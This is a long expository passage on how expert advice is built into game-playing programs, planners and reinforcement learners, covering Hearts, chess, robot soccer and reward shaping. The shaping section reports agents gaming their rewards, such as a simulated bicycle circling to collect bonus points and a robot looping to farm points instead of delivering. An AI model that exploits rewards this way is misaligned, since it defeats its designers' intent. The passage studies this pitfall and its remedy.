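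The other kind of test counts cards. Its strict form treats the opponents as void in a suit once every card of that suit has been played or is in the program's own hand. This is never wrong, but it detects voids late, because with two opponents, one must already be void when only one card of the suit is missing. A looser form would treat a suit as dangerous once many of its cards have been played, but that is a guess. If each opponent holds ten cards and the unseen cards are distributed at random, the chance that one opponent has no spades is about 47 per cent when two spades are missing and about 9 per cent when four are missing. Someone has to choose the threshold, and the original advice contains no guidance on that.

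The program replaced the expert's statement about the cards in a hand with tests of an opponent's past behaviour or a running count. A coach who sees the program lead spades into a void will think it ignored the advice, but repeating the advice more firmly won't help, because the program applied its own test correctly.

### From "avoid taking points" to "play a low card"

Mostow's first program for this work was FOO, short for First Operational Operationaliser. A person had to translate the English advice into a formal expression before FOO could start. *Example Learning System*, a page of Cardiff University course notes, shows how FOO handles the advice "avoid taking points", which is translated as `(avoid (take-points me) (trick))`.

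1. FOO replaces "avoid" and "trick" with their definitions. The goal becomes: make sure that I don't take points while each player plays a card and the winner then takes the trick.
2. It considers the two parts of a trick separately. Nobody takes points by playing a card, so only the moment when the winner takes the trick matters.
3. It replaces "take points" with its definition. The goal is now that there should be no point card that I take while the winner is taking the cards played.
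4. It compares "I take a point card" with "the winner takes a card that someone played". These describe the same event if I am the winner and the two cards are the same card. The goal becomes: don't win a trick that has points in it.
5. This still isn't something a player can do, because the winner is usually unknown when the player has to choose a card. After a few more steps FOO arrives at an instruction to play a low card when following suit in a trick that may contain points.

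The first four steps work much like algebra and preserve the meaning, but the last loses some of it. Playing a low card makes winning the trick less likely, though a five still wins if the other players play a three and a four. FOO has replaced a goal it couldn't guarantee with an action it can take whenever it has a low card.

The same advice can also lead to different procedures. Fürnkranz and colleagues list two versions of "avoid taking points" from Mostow's work. One plays a card lower than the highest so far if the trick already has points. The other searches for cards that are certain to avoid points in the current trick. The search gives a stronger assurance, but in many positions no card is certain to be safe.

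At each stage many transformations may apply, but most don't help. Mostow's later program, BAR, narrows the choice by means-ends analysis, which compares the present expression with the kind of expression required and looks for transformations that reduce the difference. It first plans in a simplified space that leaves out detail. Earlier programs of this type usually relied on a hand-written table of which transformation removes which difference. BAR works this out by analysing the transformations, so a programmer can add a new one without changing the rest of the program. According to Mostow, BAR cut the number of alternatives by a factor of about a thousand compared with an earlier operationaliser, but a person still had to choose among the remaining plans.

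The person who turns advice into a program decides what the advice means as well as how efficiently the agent can follow it. The agent will play differently depending on whether "avoid taking points" becomes a search or a rule to play a low card, and the expert who gave the advice may never learn which version the program uses.

### When pieces of advice conflict

Mostow's work produced executable advice, but a program needs more than that to play Hearts. Fürnkranz and colleagues knew of no program that had used the advice to play the game. "Get the lead" favours cards that take the trick, while "avoid taking points" often favours cards that don't. "Flush the queen" recommends leading any spade while the queen of spades is still out, and "safely flush the queen" recommends only spades below the queen. Some advice suggests every legal card. None of it includes when to follow it or how much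 it matters.

The researchers reused 11 pieces of Mostow's advice and divided them into two groups. The first recommends cards, and it contained nine pieces after they split "get rid of all cards of a suit" into one version per suit. The second describes the situation, such as whether the queen of spades is gone or an opponent is void in hearts. Their program learns how much weight to give each card recommendation in each kind of situation.

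To choose a card, the program adds up the weights of all the advice that recommends it, and plays the card with the highest total, choosing at random if there is a tie. After each trick it adjusts the weights of the advice that had recommended the card it played:

*w*(*t*) ← *w*(*t*) + 0.1 [ *w*(*t* + 1) − *w*(*t*) ]

Here *w*(*t*) is the weight of one piece of advice in the situation at trick *t*, and *w*(*t* + 1) is the weight of the same advice in the next situation. If "get the lead" has a weight of 0.5 now and 0.7 in the next situation, the current weight rises to 0.52. After the last trick, the game's result replaces *w*(*t* + 1), on a scale from 0 for the worst possible score to 1 for the best. Over many games, each weight should approach the result the program can expect when it follows that advice in that situation.

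One version of the learner kept its weights in a table. It ignored the card counts and merged some of the other tests, which left nine yes-or-no tests, or 512 possible situations. With nine weights for each situation, the table had 4,608 entries. Another version used a small neural network that took all 17 descriptions of the situation as inputs and produced the nine weights as outputs.

For comparison, the researchers built a player that chose legal cards at random and one that gave every piece of advice an equal vote. A learner that starts with equal weights plays exactly like the equal-vote player, so any improvement over that player must come from changes in the weights. Three neural-network learners trained by playing against each other. Each then played a 100,000-game tournament with fixed weights against the equal-vote player and the random player. The table shows the average points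 per game, where lower is better.

| Player | Learner 1's tournament | Learner 2's tournament | Learner 3's tournament |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned weights | 3.86 | 3.45 | 3.59 |
| Equal votes | 4.17 | 4.36 | 4.26 |
| Random | 6.90 | 7.22 | 6.97 |

All three learners won, with learned weights beating equal votes by 0.3 to 0.9 points a game. Equal votes beat random play by much more, about 2.8 points. The gaps aren't strictly comparable, since in a three-player game one player's mistakes change everyone's score, but most of the benefit seems to come from having the advice at all. Dawes found something similar with equally weighted formulas, and so did the MYCIN project when it rounded its certainty factors.

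The learners also reached almost the same best performance however they had trained. Fürnkranz and colleagues take this as a sign that the advice itself limited how much the learners could improve. Their version of Hearts has special scoring for the jack of diamonds and for "shooting the moon" (deliberately taking all the penalty cards). None of the advice covered either, and adjusting the weights could not make up for that.

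Each weight estimates the result of following one piece of advice. The program played better when it added the weights of all the advice recommending a card than when it followed the single piece of advice with the highest weight. Suppose "get the lead" has a weight of 0.6 and recommends the ace of clubs, while two other pieces of advice with weights of 0.5 both recommend the three. The program would play the three, because its weights add up to 1.0. The estimates are uncertain, so agreement between several of them is better evidence than the highest one alone. A piece of advice may also recommend half the hand, and then the program needs the others to narrow the choice.

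Adding up expected results has no clear justification either. The total isn't an estimate of anything, and the learning rule treats each piece of advice as if the program followed it alone. Fürnkranz and colleagues acknowledge this mismatch and leave it as an open problem.

### Advice that later learning can change

In the Hearts program, learning can reduce the influence of "get the lead" but can't change which cards that advice recommends. Maclin and Shavlik (1994), in *Incorporating Advice into Agents That Learn from Reinforcements*, had already built a learner that could revise the advice itself. It was a Q-learner that used a neural network to estimate the value of each action from the agent's sensor readings. An observer could watch it play and write a suggestion at any time in a simple programming language.

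Nandivada (2000), in *Artificial Neural Networks (1 of 4)*, a lecture on that work, gives an example from a video game. If an enemy is near to the west and an obstacle is near to the north, the agent should move east and then north. A compiler turns this advice into extra units in the network. One unit becomes active when both conditions hold, and its connection to the output for "move east" raises the value of that action. For the second step, another unit tracks whether the first was active a moment ago and, if so, raises the value of "move north". The language also allows loops, such as repeatedly pushing east while the agent is surrounded and able to push.

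The connections of these units are ordinary numbers in the network, and Q-learning adjusts them along with all the others. The expert's rule is therefore a starting point for the network. If moving east turns out badly when a second enemy is waiting there, training can weaken the connection or make the unit respond to the second enemy as well.

In the tests, agents moved and pushed objects around a world of enemies, obstacles and rewards. The advised agents trained for 1,000 episodes, received one set of advice, and trained for 2,000 more. The other agents trained for 3,000 episodes without advice.

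| Advice | Average total reward | Enemies captured | Rewards collected | Actions survived |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.32 | 0.15 | 3.09 | 32.7 |
| Simple moves | 1.92 | 0.28 | 3.79 | 39.6 |
| Non-local moves | 2.01 | 0.26 | 3.95 | 39.1 |
| Eliminating enemies | 1.87 | 0.44 | 3.50 | 38.3 |
| What to do when surrounded | 1.72 | 0.30 | 3.48 | 46.2 |

Every set of advice raised the total reward by between 30 and 52 per cent. The other columns suggest that the advice worked as the observer intended. Agents with advice about eliminating enemies captured the most enemies, almost three times as many as agents without advice. Agents that had learned what to do when surrounded survived the longest.

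Performance ended up at about the same level whether the observer gave the advice before training, after 1,000 episodes or after 2,000, so a coach can wait to see what the agent does badly. Maclin and Shavlik (1996) also reported in *Creating Advice-Taking Reinforcement Learners* that a second round of advice could bring further gains, and that their method did better than a naive way of using the same advice.

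The drawback is that the advice stops being readable. A doctor could ask MYCIN why it had asked a question and see the rule it was using. After 2,000 episodes of training, a rule in Maclin and Shavlik's network has become a set of altered connection strengths, and the observer can only tell whether the agent still follows the rule by watching what it does.

### Wrong advice and uncertain advice

Nandivada describes later training as a way to "wash out" poor advice. This is plausible, but only if the agent encounters situations where the advice is wrong. If bad advice keeps it out of a corridor, it may never discover that the corridor is fine.

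In *Using Advice in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues designed an agent that is guaranteed to overcome bad advice. Their advice affects only the order in which the agent explores, whereas a mistaken hard constraint can permanently rule out the best policy.

Their agent moves around a grid of rooms containing keys, locked doors, nails and holes. An expert writes advice in temporal logic, which has operators such as "always" and "eventually". The advice might be "always avoid nails" or "eventually reach the key, and after that eventually reach the door". To follow it, the agent needs a rough guide to reaching a key, so the researchers gave it a formula that estimates the distance, ignoring walls. The agent must also track how much of the advice it has already carried out.

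Without advice, the agent heads for the nearest move whose result it doesn't yet know. With advice, it prefers unknown moves that seem to bring it closer to doing what the expert recommended, and it puts off those the expert warned against. It still eventually tries every move it can reach, and by then it has an accurate model of the grid. Whatever the advice was, the agent can use this model to work out a policy that is optimal in a world without chance events and close to optimal otherwise.

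Such advice made the most difference on ten random maps, each with four rooms in a row. In 50,000 training steps, the agent without advice never reached the last door. Advice to fetch keys and go to doors wasn't enough either, because the agent kept falling into holes. Advice to avoid nails and holes worked better, and combining both kinds of advice worked best. But in a simpler room with one key and one door, the agent without advice started badly and then found the best policy sooner than agents advised to get the key. Those agents quickly learned to follow the advice and were then slow to discover anything better. Misleading advice had a similar effect on another map.

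The guarantee can therefore take a long time to apply, and it depends on the agent eventually trying what the expert told it not to do. Trying it is harmless in a simulated grid, where falling into a hole just ends the episode. For the hospital robot and the isolation wards, the expert would want a hard constraint and would have to get it right.

A different approach lets the expert express doubt from the start. Dagenais and David (2025), in *Complex Model Transformations by Reinforcement Learning with Uncertain Human Guidance*, attach a degree of uncertainty to every piece of advice. They work on software engineering, but they test the method on a vehicle crossing a frozen lake, a 12-by-12 grid in which a fifth of the squares are holes. An adviser rates squares from −2 to +2. The program turns each rating into an "opinion", a set of three numbers for belief, disbelief and uncertainty that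 add up to 1.

Suppose an adviser rates the goal square +2, with an uncertainty of 0.5. The remaining 0.5 all goes to belief, and disbelief is 0. The vehicle has four possible moves, so before training its policy gives each a probability of 0.25. The program treats that as a second opinion, with a belief of 0.25, a disbelief of 0.75 and no uncertainty. For the move that leads onto the goal square, it combines the agent's opinion (1) with the adviser's (2):

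*b* = (*b*₁*u*₂ + *b*₂*u*₁ + *b*₁*b*₂) / (1 − *b*₁*d*₂ − *b*₂*d*₁) = (0.125 + 0 + 0.125) / (1 − 0 − 0.375) = 0.4

The program then scales the four probabilities so that they add up to 1, which leaves this move at about 0.35. If the adviser had been certain, the move's probability would have been about 0.57. A rating of −2 with no uncertainty sets a move's probability to 0, so the agent starts training with something close to a ban on that move.

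Each agent made 10,000 attempts to cross the lake. Without advice, the agent succeeded about 700 times. One of the researchers then gave advice on a tenth of the squares. The agent succeeded about 9,770 times when this advice carried no uncertainty, about 6,120 times at an uncertainty of 0.4, and about 1,130 times at 0.8. At 0.6 and above, its results were not statistically significantly different from those of the agent without advice. Dagenais and David conclude that guidance helps at low to moderate uncertainty, and that early advice given with some doubt can help more than late advice given with certainty.

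But the adviser in this experiment could see the whole map. The researchers set the level of uncertainty themselves, and the advice was equally good at every level. The results show how much an agent loses when it gives good advice too little weight. Expressing doubt is mainly meant to limit the damage when advice is wrong. Testing that would require an adviser who makes mistakes and has some idea where they are likely to be.

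### Soccer advice in English

All these methods need the advice in a formal language, and most domain experts don't know one. Kuhlmann, Stone and colleagues (2004) worked on this problem in simulated robot soccer in *Guiding a Reinforcement Learner with Natural Language Advice*. Teams in a coaching competition already gave their players instructions in CLang, a formal language. The researchers wrote English versions of 500 of these instructions, such as "No one pass to the goalie".

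A program learned rules from such pairs for translating English phrases into pieces of CLang. Given "If player 2 has the ball, player 2 should pass to player 10", it first replaces "player 2 has the ball" with a formal condition and "pass to player 10" with a formal action. It then joins player 2 and the action into a directive, and the condition and the directive into a complete rule. On sentences it hadn't seen before, about a third of the translations were completely correct. Most of the others were mostly correct, though an error in one of these may still mean a pass to the wrong player.

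The researchers tested advice separately, in a game where three players try to keep the ball from two opponents. This advice was in CLang, so translation errors couldn't affect it. Whenever a piece of advice applied, the program added 2 to the value of a recommended action or subtracted 2 from the value of a discouraged one. The learner could cancel out this adjustment by changing its own estimates.

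The researchers wrote four pieces of advice after watching the players make mistakes, and ran five trials with each. Players advised to hold the ball when no opponent was within eight metres kept possession longer than players without advice, as did players advised to pass to a teammate in an undefended quarter of the field. Neither piece of advice made them learn faster. Advice to pass along open lanes helped less, and advice against passing along the edges had no consistent benefit. When several pieces were active at once, the players typically did better than without advice but worse than with one piece alone. Kuhlmann and colleagues suggest that conflicting recommendations cancelled each other out, since every piece of advice had the same fixed strength.

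Kuhlmann and colleagues also changed the game so that the players could follow the advice, by giving them a 360-degree view. A player in this simulator normally sees only a 90-degree cone, so it can't tell whether an opponent is within eight metres behind it. Mostow would instead have looked for a substitute for that information, such as where the opponent was last seen.

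## Expert guidance in programs that search

The soccer players in the last experiment used advice to choose an action in their current situation. A program that searches can also use advice to judge situations that haven't arisen yet. Most of the early work on this used chess.

### Scoring positions a few moves ahead

A chess program that looks two moves ahead, one for itself and one for its opponent, lists its possible moves and every reply to each. It scores the resulting positions with its evaluation function. The opponent will presumably choose the reply that is worst for the program, so each move is worth the lowest score among its replies. The program plays the move whose lowest score is highest. Programmers call this minimax, and a deeper search repeats the same reasoning over more moves.

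The evaluation function is usually a weighted sum:

*E*(*p*) = *w*₁*f*₁(*p*) + *w*₂*f*₂(*p*) + …

Each *f* measures one feature of the position *p*, such as how many extra pawns the program has, and each *w* is how many points that feature is worth. A pawn is usually worth about 100.

In an invented example, the program plays White. It can win a pawn by capturing with the pawn that shelters its king, or it can move a rook to an open file (a column with no pawns). Black has two sensible replies to each move.

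| White's move | Black's reply | Material and activity | King safety | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take the pawn | Queen approaches White's king | +110 | −140 | −30 |
| Take the pawn | Knight comes into play | +90 | −40 | +50 |
| Rook to the open file | Queen approaches White's king | +25 | −10 | +15 |
| Rook to the open file | Knight comes into play | +10 | 0 | +10 |

Without the king-safety term, taking the pawn is worth at least 90 and the rook move at least 10, so the program takes the pawn. With the term, taking the pawn could lead to a score of −30, so the program moves the rook. The term also changes the reply the program predicts after taking the pawn, from the knight move to the queen move. But it doesn't forbid the capture. If the pawn were a rook, worth about 400 points more, the program would still take it.

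A chess program uses expert knowledge, such as a king-safety term, to account for moves that its search can't reach. If it could search far enough to find the checkmate, it wouldn't need that term.

Stanback's *Heuristic descriptions for CHESS* (1987) lists the terms in an early version of GNU Chess, a free chess program. A pawn is worth 100 points, a knight or bishop 330, a rook 520 and a queen 980. Other terms express advice from chess books as smaller numbers.

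| Chess advice | What the program checks | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Keep pawns in front of your king | Whether the king's file, or the next one towards the corner, is open or half-open | Up to −23 in the opening, 0 in the endgame |
| Don't let the enemy pieces near your king | How many safe checks the opponent has | −6 for one, −50 for four or more |
| Castle early | Whether the king has castled, or has moved before castling | Up to +10, or up to −40 |
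| Put knights in the centre | The knight's distance from the centre | 0 in a corner, +30 in the centre |
| Avoid isolated pawns | Whether a pawn has friendly pawns on the neighbouring files | −12 at the edge, −20 in the centre |
| Push passed pawns | How far the pawn has advanced, and whether the opponent can stop it | About +15 to +300 |

Much of the expertise is knowing when each term applies. A king in the centre lowers the score by about 24 points in the opening and raises it by about 36 in the endgame, because few pieces are left to attack it and it can help its own pawns. The program estimates the stage of the game by adding up the pieces other than pawns. Chess concepts also become cruder when programmed. A "backward" pawn is one that no pawn defends and that can't safely advance to get help. Stanback's program only checks whether another pawn defends it or the square in front of it.

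### Lessons from a chess master

A programmer wrote Stanback's terms into the code, but Albert Zobrist and Frederic Carlson at the University of Southern California had already built a program that a chess player could teach. *An Advice-Taking Chess Computer* (Scientific American, 1973) described it as the first machine able to take lessons from a master. The master was Charles Kalme, rated 2,455 according to *Chess* (SIGART Newsletter, 1973).

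Chess Programming Wiki's *USC CP* explains that the lessons worked through the program's scoring function, which gave credit for about 45 patterns on the board by the time of a 1972 computer championship. A chess player could easily add more without knowing the details of the program. If Kalme had added credit for a knight on a square that no enemy pawn could attack, the program would have favoured moves that led to such positions, including in openings the lessons had never covered.

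A scheme like this lets the coach state which arrangements of pieces are good and how good they are. The coach can't directly give advice about the order of moves, such as "exchange queens before you advance that pawn", and instead has to reward a pattern in the resulting position and rely on the search to find the right order.

There is little evidence of how much Kalme's lessons helped. A newsletter announcement from 1973, reprinted by Chess for All Ages (2023), describes the program as capable of generalising from its own mistakes. It includes a game between Kalme and the program, with the players' colours left for readers to guess, but one game chosen for publicity can't show whether the program improved. Chess programs in general made almost no progress against human players between 1968 and 1973. In the same issue, the statistician I. J. Good replied to Hans Berliner, a strong player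 who also wrote chess programs. Berliner had said that 90 per cent of what he knew about chess was impossible to program, and Good welcomed this as a challenge to programmers.

### Deep Blue and its grandmaster

By 1997 programmers had encoded much more chess knowledge as numbers. *Deep Blue* (Campbell, Hoane and Hsu, 2002) describes the IBM machine that beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in a six-game match that year. Its evaluation function added up the values of about 8,000 features, some as simple as a particular piece on a particular square. The version that lost to Kasparov in 1996 had about 6,400. The team added some of the new features in response to problems in the 1996 match and others in response to test games against the grandmaster Joel Benjamin.

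This was coaching in the sense used here, although Benjamin needed engineers to carry out the corrections. A special-purpose chip recognised the features, so the team had to choose them before having the chip made. They could still change the features' values afterwards, and they set most of them by hand.

The team behind Deep Thought, Deep Blue's predecessor, had also tried setting the values from data. According to *DT eval tune*, the notes to their tuning program, the program adjusted them to make the evaluation function agree better with the winners' moves in some 868 grandmaster games. People chose the features and the games determined how much each one counted, much as experience did for the advice in the Hearts program. Deep Blue itself used a database of grandmaster games to add bonuses to moves early in the game.

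Nobody can tell from the match how much Deep Blue's evaluation function contributed. Campbell, Hoane and Hsu also credit the search chip, the many processors working in parallel, the rules for searching some lines more deeply, and the game database. Later programs did without hand-written evaluation. AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero learned theirs by playing against themselves, and Stockfish eventually replaced its own with a neural network.

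### When the score is wrong

A weighted sum can count the same thing twice. Suppose that in GNU Chess the last pawn next to a king disappears. The player loses 100 points for the pawn and a 10-point bonus for having a pawn near the king. There is also a penalty of up to 8 points for having no pawn next to the king, and another of up to 23 if the king is now on a half-open file. In total, the player can lose 41 points on top of the pawn's 100. Some of this is reasonable, since an open file lets rooks in and a missing pawn also exposes the king to other pieces. But someone who set each number separately may never have considered whether 41 was right for the combination.

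Stanback handled one overlap by subtracting 12 points for doubled pawns (two on the same file) only if they aren't also isolated. With 8,000 features there are about 32 million pairs, too many to check by hand. A coach who thinks the program underestimates attacks on the king may add a pattern that three existing terms already partly cover. MYCIN's certainty factors had the same problem when several rules reflected one underlying fact.

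Search can cause a different kind of error by finding positions where an evaluation term is misleading. GNU Chess gives a knight a bonus for being within two squares of enemy pieces. This usually means that the knight is active, but a knight stuck deep in the opponent's position can also get the bonus. Such positions may be rare in the games a coach has seen, but the program examines a huge number of positions and looks for the ones with the highest scores.

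Suppose a program chooses among equally good positions, and its scores have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 50 points. If it picks the highest-scoring of 10 positions, it will overestimate that position by about 77 points on average. With 100 positions the overestimate is about 125 points, and with 1,000 it is about 162. Real chess is more complicated because the program also assumes that the opponent will pick the lowest scores, which pushes the error the other way, and because scores for similar positions tend to be wrong together.

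Searching further often exposes a misleading score, because the search eventually reaches the capture of the trapped knight. But every search must stop somewhere. If a program is about to lose a piece, it may find a few pointless threats that delay the loss until just beyond the last move it searches. The score then looks fine, so the program plays the threats. Berliner called this the horizon effect. GNU Chess partly remedies it. If a side has more than one piece under threat of capture, the program subtracts 10 extra points and may search one move deeper.

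Guid (2010), in *Search and Knowledge for Human and Machine Problem Solving*, found that the quality of the knowledge in a program's evaluation function affects how often a deeper search changes its decision. A coach who adds a term to the function therefore has to check what the program plays when it searches with that term, as well as whether the term gives sensible scores to familiar positions.

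### Goals to reach and conditions to keep

Advice can guide a search without giving points to anything. Bratko (1979), in *Implementing Search Heuristics Using the AL1 Advice-Taking System*, describes a system in which a piece of advice sets a goal to achieve while some other condition stays true. (AL1 stands for Advice Language 1.) The expert arranges these pieces of advice in a list, and the program works through it:

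1. It takes the first piece of advice and searches for a way to force the goal. This has to include an answer to every legal reply by the opponent, and the condition has to hold throughout.
2. If it finds one, it plays accordingly.
3. If it doesn't, it tries the next piece of advice.

Bratko's test case was the chess ending of king and knight against king and rook. The player with the knight is usually trying to draw, and the main danger is that the knight gets separated from its king and trapped. Advice for that player might be to bring the king and knight together without losing the knight or getting checkmated. This makes keeping the knight a condition, so the program can't give it up for gains elsewhere, as it could if it scored positions with a weighted sum.

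Bratko reports that the advice program performed comparably to a human chess master using fairly simple concepts. This is good evidence that a few well-chosen goals can replace a lot of calculation, but it comes from an ending with only four pieces. In the middle of a game, a player can rarely force a useful goal within the range of a search, and much of the skill lies in choosing between uncertain positions.

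### Rules and procedures for planners

The same idea works outside games. A planner is a program that takes a starting situation, a goal and a list of possible actions, and searches for a sequence of actions that reaches the goal. A standard test is the blocks world, where a robot hand rearranges stacks of blocks. In Bacchus and Kabanza's experiments (*Using temporal logics to express search control knowledge for planning*, 2000), planners without special knowledge of the problem seemed to reach their limit at 11 or 12 blocks.

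People find the problem easy because they build each tower from the bottom and leave the finished part alone. Bacchus and Kabanza wrote this down as rules for their planner, TLPlan. A "good tower" is one that the planner doesn't need to take apart to reach the goal, and every other tower is bad. One rule protects good towers:

□ ∀*x* [ goodtower(*x*) → ○ ( clear(*x*) ∨ ∃*y* ( on(*y*, *x*) ∧ goodtower(*y*) ) ) ]

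The symbol □ means "always" and ○ means "in the next state". If block *x* is the top of a good tower now, then after the next action *x* must either still have nothing on it or have a block on it that is the top of a good tower. Two more rules stop the planner from adding blocks to a bad tower and from picking up a block from the table before its destination is ready.

Suppose block B is already on block C, where it belongs, and the goal is to have A on B and D on A. Under the rules, the planner may not lift B or put anything except A on it, and it must leave D on the table until A is in place. TLPlan builds its plans one action at a time and checks the rules after each action. If an action breaks a rule, TLPlan drops that plan and every extension of it.

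The person who writes the rules doesn't need to know how the planner searches, which is what McCarthy wanted for the advice taker. But Bacchus and Kabanza leave it to that person to make sure the rules exclude only unnecessary plans. A mistake in a rule can exclude every solution, whereas bad advice only slowed Toro Icarte and colleagues' agent.

*SHOP2* (Nau, Au and colleagues, 2011) describes a planner that works from procedures, whereas TLPlan's rules mark parts of the search to avoid. A person writes "methods" that break a task into smaller tasks, much like a company's standard operating procedures. To take a passenger to another city, for example, the planner chooses a plane, moves it to the passenger if necessary, boards the passenger, flies to the destination and lets the passenger off. SHOP2 explores only what its methods allow, so it will never plan a train journey unless someone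 has written a method that uses a train.

The author of a method can also tell SHOP2 which options to try first, such as the plane that needs the least fuel to fetch the passenger. These preferences can also lead to worse plans. In the same example, planes can "fly" or "zoom", and zooming is faster but uses more fuel. A planner that always zooms to save time may lose time overall, because the plane may have to stop to refuel.

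### The 2002 planning competition

*The 3rd International Planning Competition* (Long and Fox, 2011) reports the results of a 2002 competition between three planners with hand-written knowledge and eleven fully automatic ones. The table shows all three planners with hand-written knowledge and the three automatic planners that solved the most problems.

| Planner | Hand-written knowledge | Problems attempted | Problems solved |
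|---|---|---|---|
| SHOP2 | Methods | 904 | 899 |
| TLPlan | Control rules | 894 | 894 |
| TALPlanner | Control rules | 610 | 610 |
| LPG | None | 428 | 372 |
| MIPS | None | 508 | 331 |
| FF | None | 360 | 307 |

The totals aren't directly comparable, because the organisers set about 400 larger problems mainly for the hand-tailored planners, though FF tried 76 of these and solved 70. Long and Fox therefore compared the best planners of each type on the smaller problems that both had attempted. The hand-tailored planners were consistently faster but didn't consistently produce better plans. For example, LPG produced better plans than TLPlan in one group of problems where actions took fixed amounts of time.

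Expert guidance improved plan quality most clearly on a set of satellite problems. Their formal goals were almost trivial, such as having each satellite point at a certain target by the end, but the organisers scored plans by how much data the satellites collected. FF met the goals with short plans that collected no data. The people who prepared TLPlan and SHOP2 understood the scoring and wrote rules to collect more data, so their planners scored far better.

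Hand-written knowledge also introduced errors. At the previous competition, in 2000, SHOP2's predecessor produced incorrect plans in two sets of problems because its team had made mistakes when describing the problems by hand. The judges disqualified it from both sets. For SHOP2, the team wrote a program to translate the official descriptions and then added their own knowledge to the result.

Researchers have continued to use this kind of planner in practical work. *Provenance-Based Assessment of Plans in Context* (2020) lists uses of SHOP2 in air operations, cyber security and the planning of biology experiments.

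It's unclear from the competition whether the speed was worth the effort of writing the rules. Long and Fox wanted to measure that effort but found no useful way to do it. The teams had about two months to study the problems, write their rules and test them, and at least one competitor said the results would have been significantly worse with less time. It's also unclear how much of the speed came from the rules. In several sets of problems, the rules people usually wrote seemed to exclude no more states than FF's automatic method did, yet TLPlan was still faster than FF.

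## Rewards, limits and practice situations set by an expert

A planner starts with a description of what each action does, but a reinforcement learner has to discover this by trying its actions. If the only reward comes at the end of a long task, it may practise for a very long time before it receives any. An expert can help by adding shaping rewards, which are small extra rewards given along the way. But the agent then pursues those rewards too, and may learn behaviour the expert didn't intend.

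### The bicycle that went in circles

In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained a simulated agent to balance on a bicycle and ride it to a goal. The goal was 1,000 metres from the start, according to *Path Following and Stabilisation of a Bicycle Model* (2024). An agent that steers at random will fall over long before it gets there, so the researchers added a reward for riding towards the goal. At first they didn't penalise riding away from it.

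The agent learned to ride in circles around the starting point, with a radius of 20 to 50 metres. *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, a university lecture by Klassen (2016), quotes the researchers' explanation that their reward function rewarded this behaviour. The agent earned points on the half of each circle where it was getting closer to the goal and lost none on the half where it was getting further away, so it could earn the same points again on the next circle.

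Lecture slides from Brown University (2024) describe two similar problems. If the expert rewards balancing, the points for staying upright can add up to more than the reward for reaching the goal. An agent that risks falling when it turns towards the goal may then earn more points by continuing to circle. A robot soccer player that earns points for getting the ball may keep collecting those points and neglect to score. The expert can try to fix this by adjusting the size of each reward, but this is tricky in practice, according to the slides.

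The bicycle agent might not need shaping today. About 20 years after the original work, other researchers used newer learning algorithms to train a single agent to balance and reach the target without shaping.

### A shaping reward that cancels out

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of shaping reward that can't cause this problem. The expert gives every state *s* a number Φ(*s*), called its potential, which expresses how promising the state is. When the agent moves from *s* to *s*′, it receives an extra reward:

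*F* = γΦ(*s*′) − Φ(*s*)

As before, γ sets how much future reward counts. If γ is 1, the agent gains points when it moves to a more promising state and loses the same number when it moves back.

To see why this is safe, suppose the agent starts in state *s*₀, passes through *s*₁, *s*₂ and so on, and finishes in *s*ₙ. A reward that arrives one step later counts γ times as much, so the shaping rewards add up to:

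[γΦ(*s*₁) − Φ(*s*₀)] + γ[γΦ(*s*₂) − Φ(*s*₁)] + γ²[γΦ(*s*₃) − Φ(*s*₂)] + …

The first bracket contributes +γΦ(*s*₁) and the second contributes −γΦ(*s*₁), which cancel. The second also contributes +γ²Φ(*s*₂), which the third cancels, and so on along the whole path. Only the two ends are left:

γⁿΦ(*s*ₙ) − Φ(*s*₀)

If the potential is zero wherever the task can end, the total is −Φ(*s*₀). The agent can't change where it started, so shaping adds the same total to every path from that state. A policy that was five points better than another without shaping is still five points better with it, and the best policy is unchanged. If the task never ends and γ is less than 1, the first term shrinks towards zero and the result is the same.

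Klassen's lecture proves the theorem in terms of the estimates that Q-learning uses. In any state, shaping lowers the true value of every action by the same amount, Φ(*s*), so the best action does not change.

The theorem also shows that no other form of shaping can guarantee that the best policy stays the same unless the designer assumes something about the environment and its rewards, as Müller and Kudenko (2025) explain in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*. Another form may be harmless in a particular task, but the designer has to check. Ng and colleagues traced some well-known failures of shaping to rewards that didn't have the safe form.

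An example adapted from Klassen shows the difference. The hospital robot can be in four places along a corridor: the ward, the lift, radiology and the laboratory. Each move costs one point. Handing over the sample in the laboratory earns 100 points and ends the run, and γ is 1. The head porter wants to encourage the robot to head for the laboratory and considers two shaping rewards:

- **A flat bonus.** The robot gets 3 points for every move towards the laboratory.
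- **A potential.** The four places have potentials of −9, −6, −3 and 0, and the potential after the handover is also 0. The robot gets 3 points for every move towards the laboratory and loses 3 for every move away from it.

| Route | Points without shaping | With the flat bonus | With the potential |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight to the laboratory | 97 | 106 | 106 |
| One trip to the lift and back, then to the laboratory | 95 | 107 | 104 |
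| Ten trips to the lift and back, then to the laboratory | 77 | 116 | 86 |

With the flat bonus, the robot gains 2 points on the way to the lift and loses only 1 on the way back. Each round trip earns it a point, so it can always score more by delaying the delivery further. With the potential, every route scores exactly 9 points more than it did without shaping, so the direct route remains the best.

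Experts can often supply a potential quite easily, because it only has to be a rough estimate of how far the agent still has to go. Klassen describes a test in which an agent crosses a grid and each move has an 80 per cent chance of going where the agent intended. The potential was minus the distance to the goal, divided by 0.8. In another grid, the agent had to collect four flags in order before going to the goal, and the potential depended on how many flags it had already collected. An expert could describe a procedure with several steps in the same way.

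### What a bad estimate costs

The theorem guarantees that shaping doesn't change which policy is best, but the agent still has to find that policy. Wiewiora (2011) showed in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that potential-based shaping has the same effect as adding Φ(*s*) to the agent's starting estimates and then training without shaping. If the porter gives a high potential to the area around a lift that is usually out of order, the robot will therefore start with too high an estimate for that area and keep going there until experience corrects it.

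Even a perfect potential can fail, depending on the agent's starting estimates. Müller and Kudenko gave an agent the ideal potential for a 25-by-25 grid, which is the true value of each square under the best policy. The shaped reward was then zero for every best move and negative for every other move, so a single reward was enough to tell whether a move was best. The agent learned quickly when all its estimates started at zero, but when they started at −1 or at 1, it hadn't learned the task after 100,000 steps.

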